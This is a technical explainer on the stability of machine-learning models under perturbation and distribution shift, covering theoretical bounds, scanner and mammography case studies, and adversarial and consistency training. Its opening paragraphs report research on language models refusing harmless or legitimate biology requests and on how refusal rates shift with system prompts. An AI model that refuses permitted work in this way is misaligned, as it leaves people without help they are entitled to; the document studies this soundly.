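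Judges can disagree even when the definition is fixed. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judge models and found that their results had a correlation of 0.99 for refusals of harmless requests, but only 0.36 for harmful compliance in borderline replies, such as those that give indirect help after a warning. Simple programs that look for words such as "sorry" do worse, and the one that Zhou and colleagues tried missed most of the unsafe replies.

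Many products also place a standing instruction, or system prompt, before the user's message. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried alternative versions of this instruction with 36 requests about biological research, many of them legitimate. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the three other models. Some of this variation may be appropriate, because a different instruction can change what a model should do.

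The Anthropic models' refusals may be stable because of the service through which users reach the models. In the main test, 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same safety-policy code, and Weidener and colleagues think the service explains this pattern better than the models' parameters do. If so, a company that runs the same model behind a different service cannot count on equally stable refusals and has to repeat the test on the complete system.

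## What tests around known inputs say about changed conditions

The inputs a model receives in use differ from its training data, and the difference tends to grow over time. The main safety argument for stability is that a stable model changes its answers only gradually as its inputs drift, so a small change in conditions should do little harm, and users should notice performance declining before it collapses.

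The argument is correct for changes that stay inside the tested neighbourhoods. Suppose a proof shows that the landing aid's estimate moves by at most 2 m when each pixel's brightness changes by up to 0.02, and haze then brightens every pixel by 0.2. That is ten steps of 0.02, so even if the model were equally stable at every step, the estimate could move by 20 m, four times the error the controller can absorb. The proof covers only the first step, and the other nine start from hazy images that nobody tested, where the estimate could move by more than 2 m per step.

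Drift is not always gradual either. When a hospital replaces a scanner, every image changes on the same day.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Researchers distinguish kinds of shift by what changes and what stays the same. The examples here concern a model that looks for cancer in scanned tissue slides.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | The correct answer for each input | A new scanner gives the slides a bluer tint |
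| Label shift | How common each correct answer is | What the inputs with each answer look like | The laboratory starts receiving more patients with cancer |
| Concept shift | The correct answer for some inputs | Often the inputs themselves | Pathologists start counting a borderline growth as cancer |

A stability test compares a model's outputs with one another, so it is informative mainly about covariate shift. If pathologists revise a definition, the model still gives each slide the same output, and comparing outputs cannot reveal that some are now wrong.

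Real shifts often combine these kinds, so it helps to test them separately. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) changes where the slides come from in one test and the mix of cancer grades in another. The draft ISO/IEC standard likewise treats familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions as a departure from the intended domain.

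### Xu and Mannor's bound

In learning theory, Xu and Mannor's *Robustness and Generalization* (2010) gives one precise link between stability and performance on unseen inputs. Xu and Mannor divide all possible examples, each an input with its correct answer, into K cells without looking at the training data. They call a learning algorithm (K, ε)-robust if the trained model's loss on any example differs by at most ε from its loss on any training example in the same cell. This condition compares a single trained model's losses on two similar inputs, whereas Bousquet and Elisseeff's stability concerns the effect of removing a training example and retraining.

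If the loss lies between 0 and M and the algorithm has this property, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

|R − R_emp| ≤ ε + M · √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n ).

As before, R_emp is the training loss and R the expected loss.

The proof compares the two averages cell by cell. Within a cell that contains training examples, the losses differ by at most ε. The averages can also differ because the training set has, by chance, too many examples from some cells and too few from others. The second term bounds this difference and grows with √(K/n), because more cells leave fewer examples in each.

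With 100 cells, 100,000 training examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.04. If ε is 0.02, the expected loss is within 0.06 of the training loss, which is a useful guarantee.

The second term rises steeply with the number of inputs, and a photograph has 150,000. Even with ten inputs, cutting each into ten slices makes 10 billion cells and raises the second term to 372, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 1.4 trillion training examples. Using only two slices per input leaves 1,024 cells and a second term of 0.12, but each cell then spans half the range of every input, and few models have a nearly constant loss over so wide a region.

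Later researchers have tightened the result. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) gives versions that depend on the training data actually drawn. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) describes one improvement to the second term as exponential, while the role of ε is unchanged. It also points out that a model can do well on new examples even if the algorithm that trained it is not robust.

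For changed conditions, the more serious limit is that new examples must come from the same source as the training data. As the proof shows, the condition does not limit the loss in a cell with no training examples. If a new scanner puts 30% of its images in such cells, the loss on those images can be anything up to the maximum, which alone can raise the average loss by as much as 0.3. More training data from the old scanner would not help if none of it falls in those cells.

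### The Wasserstein bound

A second result applies when the inputs change, as long as the size of the change is known. It uses the Wasserstein distance, W, to measure the change. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) explain this distance in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* using two piles of earth. One pile represents the inputs in training and the other the inputs in use. W is the least average distance the earth must move to turn the first pile into the second.

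If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, then

|R_use − R_train| ≤ L × W.

Each training input can be paired with the input it moves to when conditions change. The loss changes by at most L times the distance between the two, so the average loss changes by at most L times the average distance.

With L = 2, a shift of 0.05 adds at most 0.10 to the expected loss. A shift of 3 gives a limit of 6, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

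Even a reassuring result limits only the average loss. A shift of 0.05 could mean that every image changes by 0.05, or that one image in twenty changes by 1. In the second case, the model could fail on every altered image, raising the average loss by 0.05, without violating the bound. If those images all came from one clinic, the guarantee would not protect its patients.

L also has to hold everywhere between the old inputs and the new ones, but a local Lipschitz constant measured around test points applies only near those points. Upper bounds for a whole network tend to be very loose. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) compared two guarantees based on the Wasserstein distance on artificial data and found that both became looser as the model became more complex. Its own method avoids this by using a different measure of the shift and only the average and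 variance of the loss on the original data. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) also avoids a global Lipschitz constant. It applies transformations to the inputs when the model runs, as randomized smoothing does with noise, and guarantees the accuracy for every shift up to a certain Wasserstein distance.

W is also hard to measure, because a tester has only samples. Kuhn and colleagues show that the distance between a sample of N points and the distribution it came from can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/m) when there are m inputs. At that rate, halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many samples with ten inputs, and 2^784 times as many with the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image.

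### Why the bound covers the loss and not the output

The L in this bound is a property of the loss, which depends on the correct answer as well as the model's output. The runway detector that always outputs "clear" is perfectly stable, but its loss jumps from 0 to 1 when a small obstacle is added to an empty runway. If obstacles become more common, its average loss rises despite its perfect stability.

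For a model that estimates a number, the error is |f(x) − t(x)|, where f(x) is the model's estimate and t(x) is the true value. The error's Lipschitz constant L can be as large as the sum of the Lipschitz constants of f and t, so a tester has to show that the true value changes slowly as well as the estimate.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a model's proven Lipschitz bound to calculate an upper limit on its expected loss after a distribution shift. The method requires a loss that varies smoothly with the prediction and an upper limit on the size of the shift, which the developer either sets in advance or estimates from data. It also assumes covariate shift, meaning that each input keeps its correct answer.

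Without that last assumption, the bound can fail. In the earlier fraud detector example, the criminals' payments may look exactly like the innocent ones they copy. The distance between the old and new inputs is then zero, and so is the bound on the change in loss, but the detector is now wrong about every one of those payments.

### Measuring stability on the shifted data

These bounds are often too loose to use, but stable models might still do better under shift in practice. In *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) tested 150 image classifiers on eight test sets. One was the standard ImageNet test set, and the others included sketches, artworks, blurred photographs, and photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them.

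One study compared each classifier's label for an image with its label for a copy rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°, or for a copy without colour. If the labels differed, the score was 0. If they agreed, the score was √(p × p′), where p and p′ are the probabilities the classifier gave that label for the original and the copy. Across classifiers, the correlation between average rotation score and accuracy was above 0.9, even on the shifted test sets.

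The score only partly measures stability. A classifier that gives both images the same label with a probability of 0.4 each time scores 0.4, although its answer has not changed. Deng and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is closer to the definition of stability because it compares the two lists of probabilities directly. On the standard test set, its correlation with accuracy was −0.86, so classifiers whose outputs changed less tended to be more accurate. On three shifted sets, the correlation was between −0.30 and 0.13, which is too weak to be useful. One reason is that a classifier that is unsure about both images gives two flat lists of probabilities, which look alike even when the top labels differ.

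Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, used a measure that does not use the model's confidence, which they later renamed neighbourhood invariance. They made ten altered copies of each test input and recorded the share of copies that received the most common label among them. They applied this to 3,222 models that classified images, judged the sentiment of product reviews or decided whether one sentence follows from another. The tests covered more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. For example, a model might be trained on book reviews and tested on toy reviews.

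With RandAugment, a standard mixture of random edits, the measure ranked two image models in the same order as their accuracy on the new domain about 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With copies that had a random patch erased, or that were only flipped and cropped, the figure was about 60%, so how informative the test was depended largely on the choice of perturbation.

The results were weaker on clinical notes, which were full of medical terms missing from the training domains. For the simpler of two kinds of language model, the best version of the measure ranked about 62% of pairs correctly, down from 77% on ordinary text. For RoBERTa, which had first learned from a large body of text, the figure fell from 88% to 77%. Replacing words at random had worked quite well for RoBERTa on ordinary text, but it did no better than guessing on the clinical notes.

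Both studies measured stability around the new inputs by perturbing sketches or clinical notes and checking whether the answers changed. The test needs no correct answers, so it is useful to someone who has unlabelled data from the new conditions. However, to predict accuracy from this measure, Ng and colleagues first had to fit a line to other models' results on labelled data from the new domain. Neither study shows that a model that is stable around familiar inputs will also be accurate on unfamiliar ones.

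### Robustness to artificial and natural changes

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined that question more directly in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Some conditions artificially changed familiar images by adding noise, simulated fog or small perturbations found with projected gradient descent (PGD). Others used new, unmodified photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2, whose creators tried to repeat the way the original test set was collected.

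More accurate classifiers usually do better on any test set, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from ordinary accuracy. They fitted a curve β that predicts a classifier's accuracy on the new set from its accuracy on the standard one, using classifiers trained without any special attention to robustness. They then defined

effective robustness = accuracy on the new set − β(accuracy on the standard set).

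If classifiers with 80% accuracy on the standard set usually get 70% on the new one, a classifier that gets 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

Robustness to artificial changes barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur, simulated weather and similar changes, and −0.05 for PGD adversarial attacks. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

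This helps explain why Deng and colleagues found such strong correlations. They compared their score with plain accuracy, and a better classifier is likely to score well on both. Their result shows that one can pick out good classifiers without labels, but not that making a given classifier more stable would make it more accurate under shift.

Stability to artificial perturbations did carry over to small natural changes. On the two collections of adjacent video frames described earlier, classifiers trained to withstand PGD had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But the training lowered their accuracy so much that, among ResNet-50 networks, they were still 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks on the worst frames in the first collection, and 0.7 points less accurate in the second.

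There were exceptions among the larger shifts too. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renderings, one network trained with PGD had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. Training on much more varied data was the only method that helped across several natural shifts, and it did not always work. At best, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

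Training for stability can also make a model worse when conditions change. Suppose 95% of the cancer images in a training set come from a clinic that prints a large marker in the corner. Small pixel changes cannot erase the marker, so a network trained to withstand them may rely on it more than on the faint texture of a tumour. That network would be very stable under small pixel changes but would fail at a clinic that doesn't print the marker. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies this trade-off using misleading features that match the correct answer in 95% of the training data. It finds that perturbing the training data can sometimes improve performance under changed conditions too.

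### Simulated weather and growing shifts

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) examined whether simulated driving conditions can replace real ones in tests. The models label every pixel of a street scene, and all were trained on the same collection of pictures. The researchers tested them on artificially altered pictures from that collection and on real photographs of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog.

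| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial changes are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models. The average result partly supports this, but the results for individual hazards are less reassuring. Artificial frost, for example, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, which suggests that how an effect looks is a poor guide to how a model will respond to it.

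The correlations also do not control for ordinary accuracy, so some of the 0.76 may only reflect that models with higher ordinary accuracy do better under all conditions. A correlation measures how consistently the models rank, so a developer could not use even a perfect one to work out how often the best model fails in snow.

The size of the change matters as well as its type. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on images that gradually depart from ordinary photographs, and finds that the ranking of the classifiers can change as the difference grows. The ranking also changed when the researchers altered the contrast of ordinary test images at seven levels. The model that copes best with slight haze may therefore not be the one that copes best with thick fog, and a single average over all levels would hide this.

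### The same slide on several scanners

Medical scanners make good test cases because a laboratory can scan one glass slide on several machines. The tissue and the correct answer stay the same, so any difference in a model's output comes from the scanner or from variation between scans.

Changed conditions can greatly reduce a model's performance. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) trained models to find dividing cells in breast tumours, using 200 cases and four scanners. The models were scored by F1, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct. The average F1 score was 0.683 when models were tested on images from the scanner they were trained on, and 0.325 when they had been trained on a single different scanner. A standard measure of the distance between the two sets of images did not reflect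 these drops, so the measured size of a shift may not predict how much harm it does.

*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that changing the scanner reduced performance in 11 of 14 settings. On average, performance dropped most for MRI and hardly at all for CT, perhaps because the appearance of an MRI image depends more on how the scanner is configured.

Pathologists now often build their tools on foundation models, large networks that turn an image of tissue into a list of numbers for smaller models to use. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, tested 14 of them on 384 breast cancer slides, each scanned on five machines. None was reliably stable across scanners, and newer or larger models were not consistently better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against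 stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that a benchmark of 20 such models on data from 34 medical centres also showed persistent sensitivity to differences unrelated to the tissue.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) found that changing the scanner moved all these lists of numbers by roughly the same amount in the same direction. The researchers then searched for the image of the same piece of tissue from a different scanner. A scanner-sensitive model can easily rank a neighbouring piece of tissue above the true match because the two look nearly identical. Subtracting the common movement helped but did not remove the problem.

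Further training worked better, raising the average score of ten models on a robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports that the models also improved on other tasks, so at least for them, greater stability across scanners did not reduce accuracy.

Thiringer and colleagues also found that the AUC, a common performance measure, often stayed the same while the models' predicted probabilities changed. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with cancer gets a higher score than a random patient without it. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.2, the patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But a patient with cancer whose score falls from 0.6 to 0.4 drops below a threshold of 0.5, so the model no longer flags the cancer.

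### Mammography on three devices

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three devices. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. They first chose one threshold for all three devices, 23, which best balanced missed cancers against false alarms. They then chose the best threshold for each device. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the system flagged.

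| Device | Median score, all mammograms | Median score, cancers found at screening | Sensitivity at a threshold of 23 | Best threshold for the device | Sensitivity at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 75 | 90.5% | 37 | 87.8% |
| GE | 8 | 74 | 90.5% | 30 | 90.5% |
| Philips | 3 | 28 | 65.7% | 16 | 77.1% |

At the common threshold, the system missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found at screening on the Philips device. With a separate threshold for that device, it missed 8. Radiologists working without the system had caught 94% of the known cancers on that device, so most of them were visible in the images.

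An executive of the manufacturer, iCAD, said that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic devices. That would explain the pattern, although the company has not published details. Even if the system was stable around Siemens images, testing it on them could not have shown how it would score Philips images.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The Philips group included only 35 cancers, two of them diagnosed within a year of a clear result, so the true sensitivity at the common threshold could be anywhere from 48% to 81%. Each device imaged different women, though the scores still differed by about 10 points after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and other factors. They also chose each threshold on the same mammograms they used to measure its performance, which tends to make the results look too good.

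Other evidence on mammography is mixed. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* compared two manufacturers' devices and found almost the same AUC, 0.93 and 0.92, but at one threshold sensitivity was 90.1% on the first and 81.8% on the second. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a simulation based on 275,900 mammograms, found that one human reader plus AI did no worse than two human readers, within a set margin, for every manufacturer and site. A human reader can catch some of what the AI misses, so that result concerns the screening procedure more than the stability of the model.

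### Replacing a slide scanner

A hypothetical laboratory uses a model to flag cancer in tissue slides and plans to replace its scanner. It already has certificates showing that the model's label stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 0.02. The laboratory scans 1,000 archived slides, 100 of which show cancer, on both the old and new scanners.

For 150 slides, the two images differ by no more than 0.02 at any point once the laboratory has lined them up. If the old image has a certificate, the model must give the new image the same label. The original tests were made for changes this small, so their results apply fully to these slides.

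The other 850 pairs differ by more, so the certificates don't cover them and the laboratory has to run the model. Suppose the label changes for 51 slides, always from "cancer" to "no cancer". That is a flip rate of 5.1% over the whole set.

| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 66 |
| False alarms, out of 900 | 90 | 63 |
| Overall accuracy | 90.0% | 90.3% |

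Accuracy has gone up slightly, but the model now misses 34 cancers instead of 10. Since every flip is in the same direction, the new scanner probably lowers the scores, and a lower threshold may catch some of the newly missed cancers. The laboratory should choose that threshold using some of the slides and test it on the rest. The mammography results suggest that a lower threshold may not be enough.

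The archive has the old mix of patients, so tests on it cannot show the effect of a label shift. If the laboratory also starts taking referrals from a cancer clinic, and the share of slides with cancer rises from 10% to 30%, a model that flags 90% of cancers will miss 30 per 1,000 slides instead of 10, even though its answer for any given slide stays the same. The laboratory can calculate the new number of misses in advance if it knows the new share and if the new patients' cancers look like the old ones.

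A change in what a label means is harder to notice. Suppose pathologists decide that a borderline growth, present in 20 of the archived slides, now counts as cancer, and the model has always labelled it "no cancer". On the old scanner, the images and the model's outputs do not change, so the flip rate is zero and every certificate remains valid. But the model now finds only 90 of 120 cancers, so its sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 75%. The laboratory will discover this only if someone relabels the slides under the new definition.

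## What to do when a model fails the tests

A failed stability test shows that two similar inputs got answers that differ too much, but it doesn't show why. The cause may lie in the model, its training data or the stability requirement itself. Developers who retrain before finding the cause can use a lot of computing time on a fault that retraining cannot fix.

### Finding the cause

Suppose the landing aid exceeds its 2 m tolerance on inputs close to 60 of 1,000 test images. The developers compare each of these counterexamples with its test image and with the most similar training images, then sort the 60 cases into groups.

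| What the developers find | Cases | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar training image has the wrong distance recorded | 6 | Wrong labels | Correct the labels and retrain |
| No training image is similar, and most of the cases are at dawn | 25 | Sparse data | Collect more images at dawn |
| In haze, the perturbation erases the only visible runway edge | 9 | Flawed requirement | Correct the neighbourhood |
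| Many similar training images have correct distances | 20 | Sensitive model | Retrain for stability |

Wrong labels can force a model to be unstable. If two training images differ by only 0.01 in brightness but have recorded distances of 500 m and 540 m, any model that fits both has a slope of at least 4,000 m per unit of brightness, which is 40 times the limit derived earlier for this system. Such errors also occur in well-known collections. Yang and colleagues found three pairs of duplicate images with conflicting labels in Restricted ImageNet.

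Developers should change the requirement only for a reason that would apply equally if the model had passed. Here, the reason is that nobody could judge the distance without seeing the runway edge.

It also helps to check whether the failures are concentrated in certain outputs, so that retraining can focus on them. In the Airbus stress networks, Ducoffe found that about 40% of the outputs were problematic and most of the others were naturally stable.

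### Data augmentation and stability training

The simplest way to retrain is data augmentation, which adds perturbed copies of the training inputs and labels each copy with the original's correct answer. Training then minimises the average of ℓ(f(x′), y), where x′ is a perturbed copy of the input x and y is the correct answer for x.

Augmentation can make the original task harder to learn. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) trained a network to rank images by similarity. They scored it by the number of comparisons it got right minus the number it got wrong. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training images lowered the score from 7,312 to 6,300, and noise of 0.2 lowered it to 5,065.

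Their alternative, stability training, keeps the original task on clean inputs only and adds a separate term for stability:

L₀(x) + α · D(f(x), f(x′)).

L₀ is the ordinary loss, D measures the difference between the two outputs, and α sets the weight of D. Both terms are necessary, because a model that gives the same output for every input makes D zero.

On ImageNet, stability training left accuracy on unaltered images almost unchanged, at 77.9% compared with 77.8%, but raised accuracy on heavily compressed images from 61.1% to 67.9%. The network had trained on random noise, not compression, so some of the stability carried over to a different perturbation. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) also reports better results from stability training than from augmentation on a range of distortions absent from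 training. Such gains do not guarantee stability on real near-duplicates, as the video tests described earlier showed.

Stability training runs the network on two versions of every example. To save time, Zheng and colleagues first trained the network in the ordinary way, then applied stability training only to its last layers. They report that this worked as well as using it throughout.

For a model that outputs a number, the stability term can take the tolerance into account. Ducoffe describes a version that leaves an output alone if it is within the limits and otherwise pulls it back to the nearest limit. Suppose the tolerance is 2 m and the landing aid estimates 500 m for the clean image. An estimate of 501 m for the noisy copy then incurs no penalty, while an estimate of 505 m is pulled towards 502 m. This suits the stress networks better than training every copy towards the original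 answer, because the true stress also changes when the loads do.

### Consistency training for language models

Consistency training applies the same idea to reworded prompts. Developers record the model's answer a to prompt x, then train the model to give the same answer to a rewording x′ by minimising −log P(a | x′). They use answers from the current version of the model because answers from an older version would also teach it that version's habits. A variant trains the model to produce similar internal activations for both prompts.

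Consistency training copies the model's original answers, including its mistakes. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in their original wording and 80% when they are reworded. Perfect consistency training would bring both figures to 90%, and the model would still get the remaining 10% wrong in every wording. For safety training, developers therefore have to remove harmful replies before using the rest as targets.

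The model may also learn to ignore differences that matter. After training, developers should test it on new rewordings and on minimal pairs such as "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg". If they trained it to refuse harmful requests consistently, they also need to check that it still answers harmless ones.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces random perturbations with the most damaging ones that a search can find. It chooses the model's parameters to minimise the average of

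max ℓ(f(x′), y), over all x′ in N(x).

At each training step, the trainer searches for a harmful x′ near every example, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), and updates the parameters to reduce the loss there. Ten steps of PGD need ten extra gradients, so each update takes about 11 times as much computation as usual. The search only approximates the maximum loss, so the finished model has no guarantee of stability.

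Training against a single-step attack, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes much less computation but can fail suddenly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded one such failure on CIFAR-10. Within one pass through the training data, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. The network still withstood the one-step attack used in training, and its accuracy on unaltered images rose. Accuracy under a weak three-step attack also rose, to 86%. Developers therefore have to monitor training with a stronger attack than the one they train on.

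Pan's remedy keeps a running average of the network's parameters and resets the network to that average when its accuracy under ten-step PGD drops. On CIFAR-10, the training method Pan designed collapsed in half its runs without these resets and in none with them. On CIFAR-100, the method with resets slightly outperformed multi-step training while using about half the computation. The resets do not work for plain FGSM training, because the average drifts too.

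### Penalties on the Jacobian

Another approach penalises steep slopes directly. The trainer minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · ‖J(x)‖²,

where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of the outputs' gradients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is cheaper than a ten-step search, but the trainer has to differentiate a quantity that is itself a derivative. Computing the whole Jacobian takes one backward pass per output, so in practice trainers often estimate its size from a few random directions or penalise only the gradient of the loss.

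The penalty applies only at the training points. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a function could be flat at 1.00 and 1.10, incurring no penalty, and still have its spike at 1.05.

Yang and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel. TRADES, in the last row, is similar to stability training but uses the worst perturbation a search can find instead of a random one. Each slope is the steepest that a search found near a test image, averaged over the test images.

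| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under PGD | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |

The gradient penalty made the network almost as smooth as adversarial training did, but only half as accurate under attack as the adversarially trained network. Penalizing gradients can also shrink the margins between the scores, which cancels some of the benefit.

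### Networks with a built-in bound

Developers can also design a network so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a known value. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of work on such networks. Most use layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network's constant is also at most 1. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W meets this condition if W never stretches a vector. Trainers enforce it in one of these ways:

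- They add a penalty that pushes W towards a matrix that preserves lengths. This is simple but only approximate.
- They let training adjust a set of unrestricted numbers and compute W from them with a formula that always gives an allowed matrix. The condition then holds exactly, but the formula adds computation to every training step.
- They start from an allowed matrix and change the training algorithm so that every update leads to another one.

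A single run of a 1-Lipschitz network is enough to certify its answer, because the safe Euclidean distance is the margin (the gap between the top two scores) divided by √2. Training also has to make the margins large, or the certified distances will be valid but very small.

The bound rules out some popular designs. The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks. More precise bounds for ordinary designs take a lot of computation to use in training. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, add the square of a bound to the loss, but the step that needs the most computation takes eight times as long when the number of neurons doubles. For large networks, they propose an approximation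 that needs less computation.

A certificate is reliable only if the bound behind it is calculated correctly. A common algorithm for estimating a matrix's largest stretch approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the bound too low and the certified distance too long. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration that exploited flaws in one certifier. The certifier certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images, but attacks found counterexamples within the certified distance for more than the remaining 1.58%.

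### Robust overfitting

Training for stability can work on the training points but fail on unseen ones. Yang and colleagues' network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, correctly classified about 93% of the training images under PGD attack but only 43.5% of the test images.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured the error rate on test images under PGD attacks throughout training. They found that it rises late in training, and called this robust overfitting.

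| Images | Largest change per pixel | Lowest error under PGD | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

In ordinary training, developers can often continue for as long as they like without harming test accuracy. If they do the same in adversarial training, the final model may be much less stable than it was partway through. Accuracy on unaltered images may not reveal the problem. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an adversarially trained network lost its resistance to attack on 10% of the test images after its best point, while the features it needed to classify the unaltered versions remained intact.

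The standard remedy is early stopping, in which developers measure accuracy under attack on a validation set during training and keep the best version. With early stopping, plain adversarial training had an error rate of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 43.4% reported for the newer TRADES method. Rice and colleagues chose the best moment using the test images, so these figures are slightly optimistic. Of the other remedies they tried, only extra unlabelled data could give better results, but it made them vary widely during training.

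Newer methods have not removed the problem. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found that a newer training algorithm learned faster but still overfitted late in training, and it recommends the same early stopping. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) found a related gap between a vision-language model's performance on the classes it had trained on and its performance on new ones, at every learning rate and length of training the researchers tried.

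Enlarging a network can reduce its certified accuracy even when the network has a built-in Lipschitz bound. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) enlarged such a network from 64 million to 256 million parameters in *LipNeXt*. Its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but the share it classified correctly with a certified distance of 0.42 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding computer-generated training images raised the larger network's share to 54.9%.

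### The dispute over accuracy

Most of these methods make networks more stable but less accurate on unaltered images, and researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones tended to have counterexamples closer to their test images. This correlation cannot show whether better training would have avoided the problem.

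In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which high accuracy and stability are incompatible. The correct label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals y 95% of the time, and no small perturbation can change its sign. There are also many weak features, each equal to ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature is almost useless alone, but their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label changes that mean to −0.03y, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

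No classifier can avoid this trade-off between accuracy and robustness. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such unaltered inputs make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it gets at most a fifth of the matching attacked inputs right. Since these attacked inputs make up 95% of the data, its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. For a classifier with 96% accuracy, the limit is 76%.

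The proof assumes that the classes overlap and that an attacker can move all the weak features far enough to imitate the other class. But Yang and colleagues point out that the classes in common image collections are far enough apart for a perfectly accurate and stable classifier to exist at the usual perturbation sizes, so they blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy. On MNIST, training their larger network with TRADES raised its accuracy under PGD from 86.0% to 98.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at about 99.6%.

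Their argument also has gaps. They measured the distances between collected images, and other images from the same source could be closer together. The classifier in their proof needs the distance from an input to every possible member of each class, which no finite training set provides. So they show that accuracy and stability are compatible on this data, but not that anyone can learn such a classifier from 50,000 examples.

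### The size of a smooth model

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, found another obstacle, which is the number of parameters. Fitting n training examples generally takes about n parameters. They proved that fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the number of input values. More precisely, if a model with p parameters fits noisy data more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

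L ≥ √(nd / p),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

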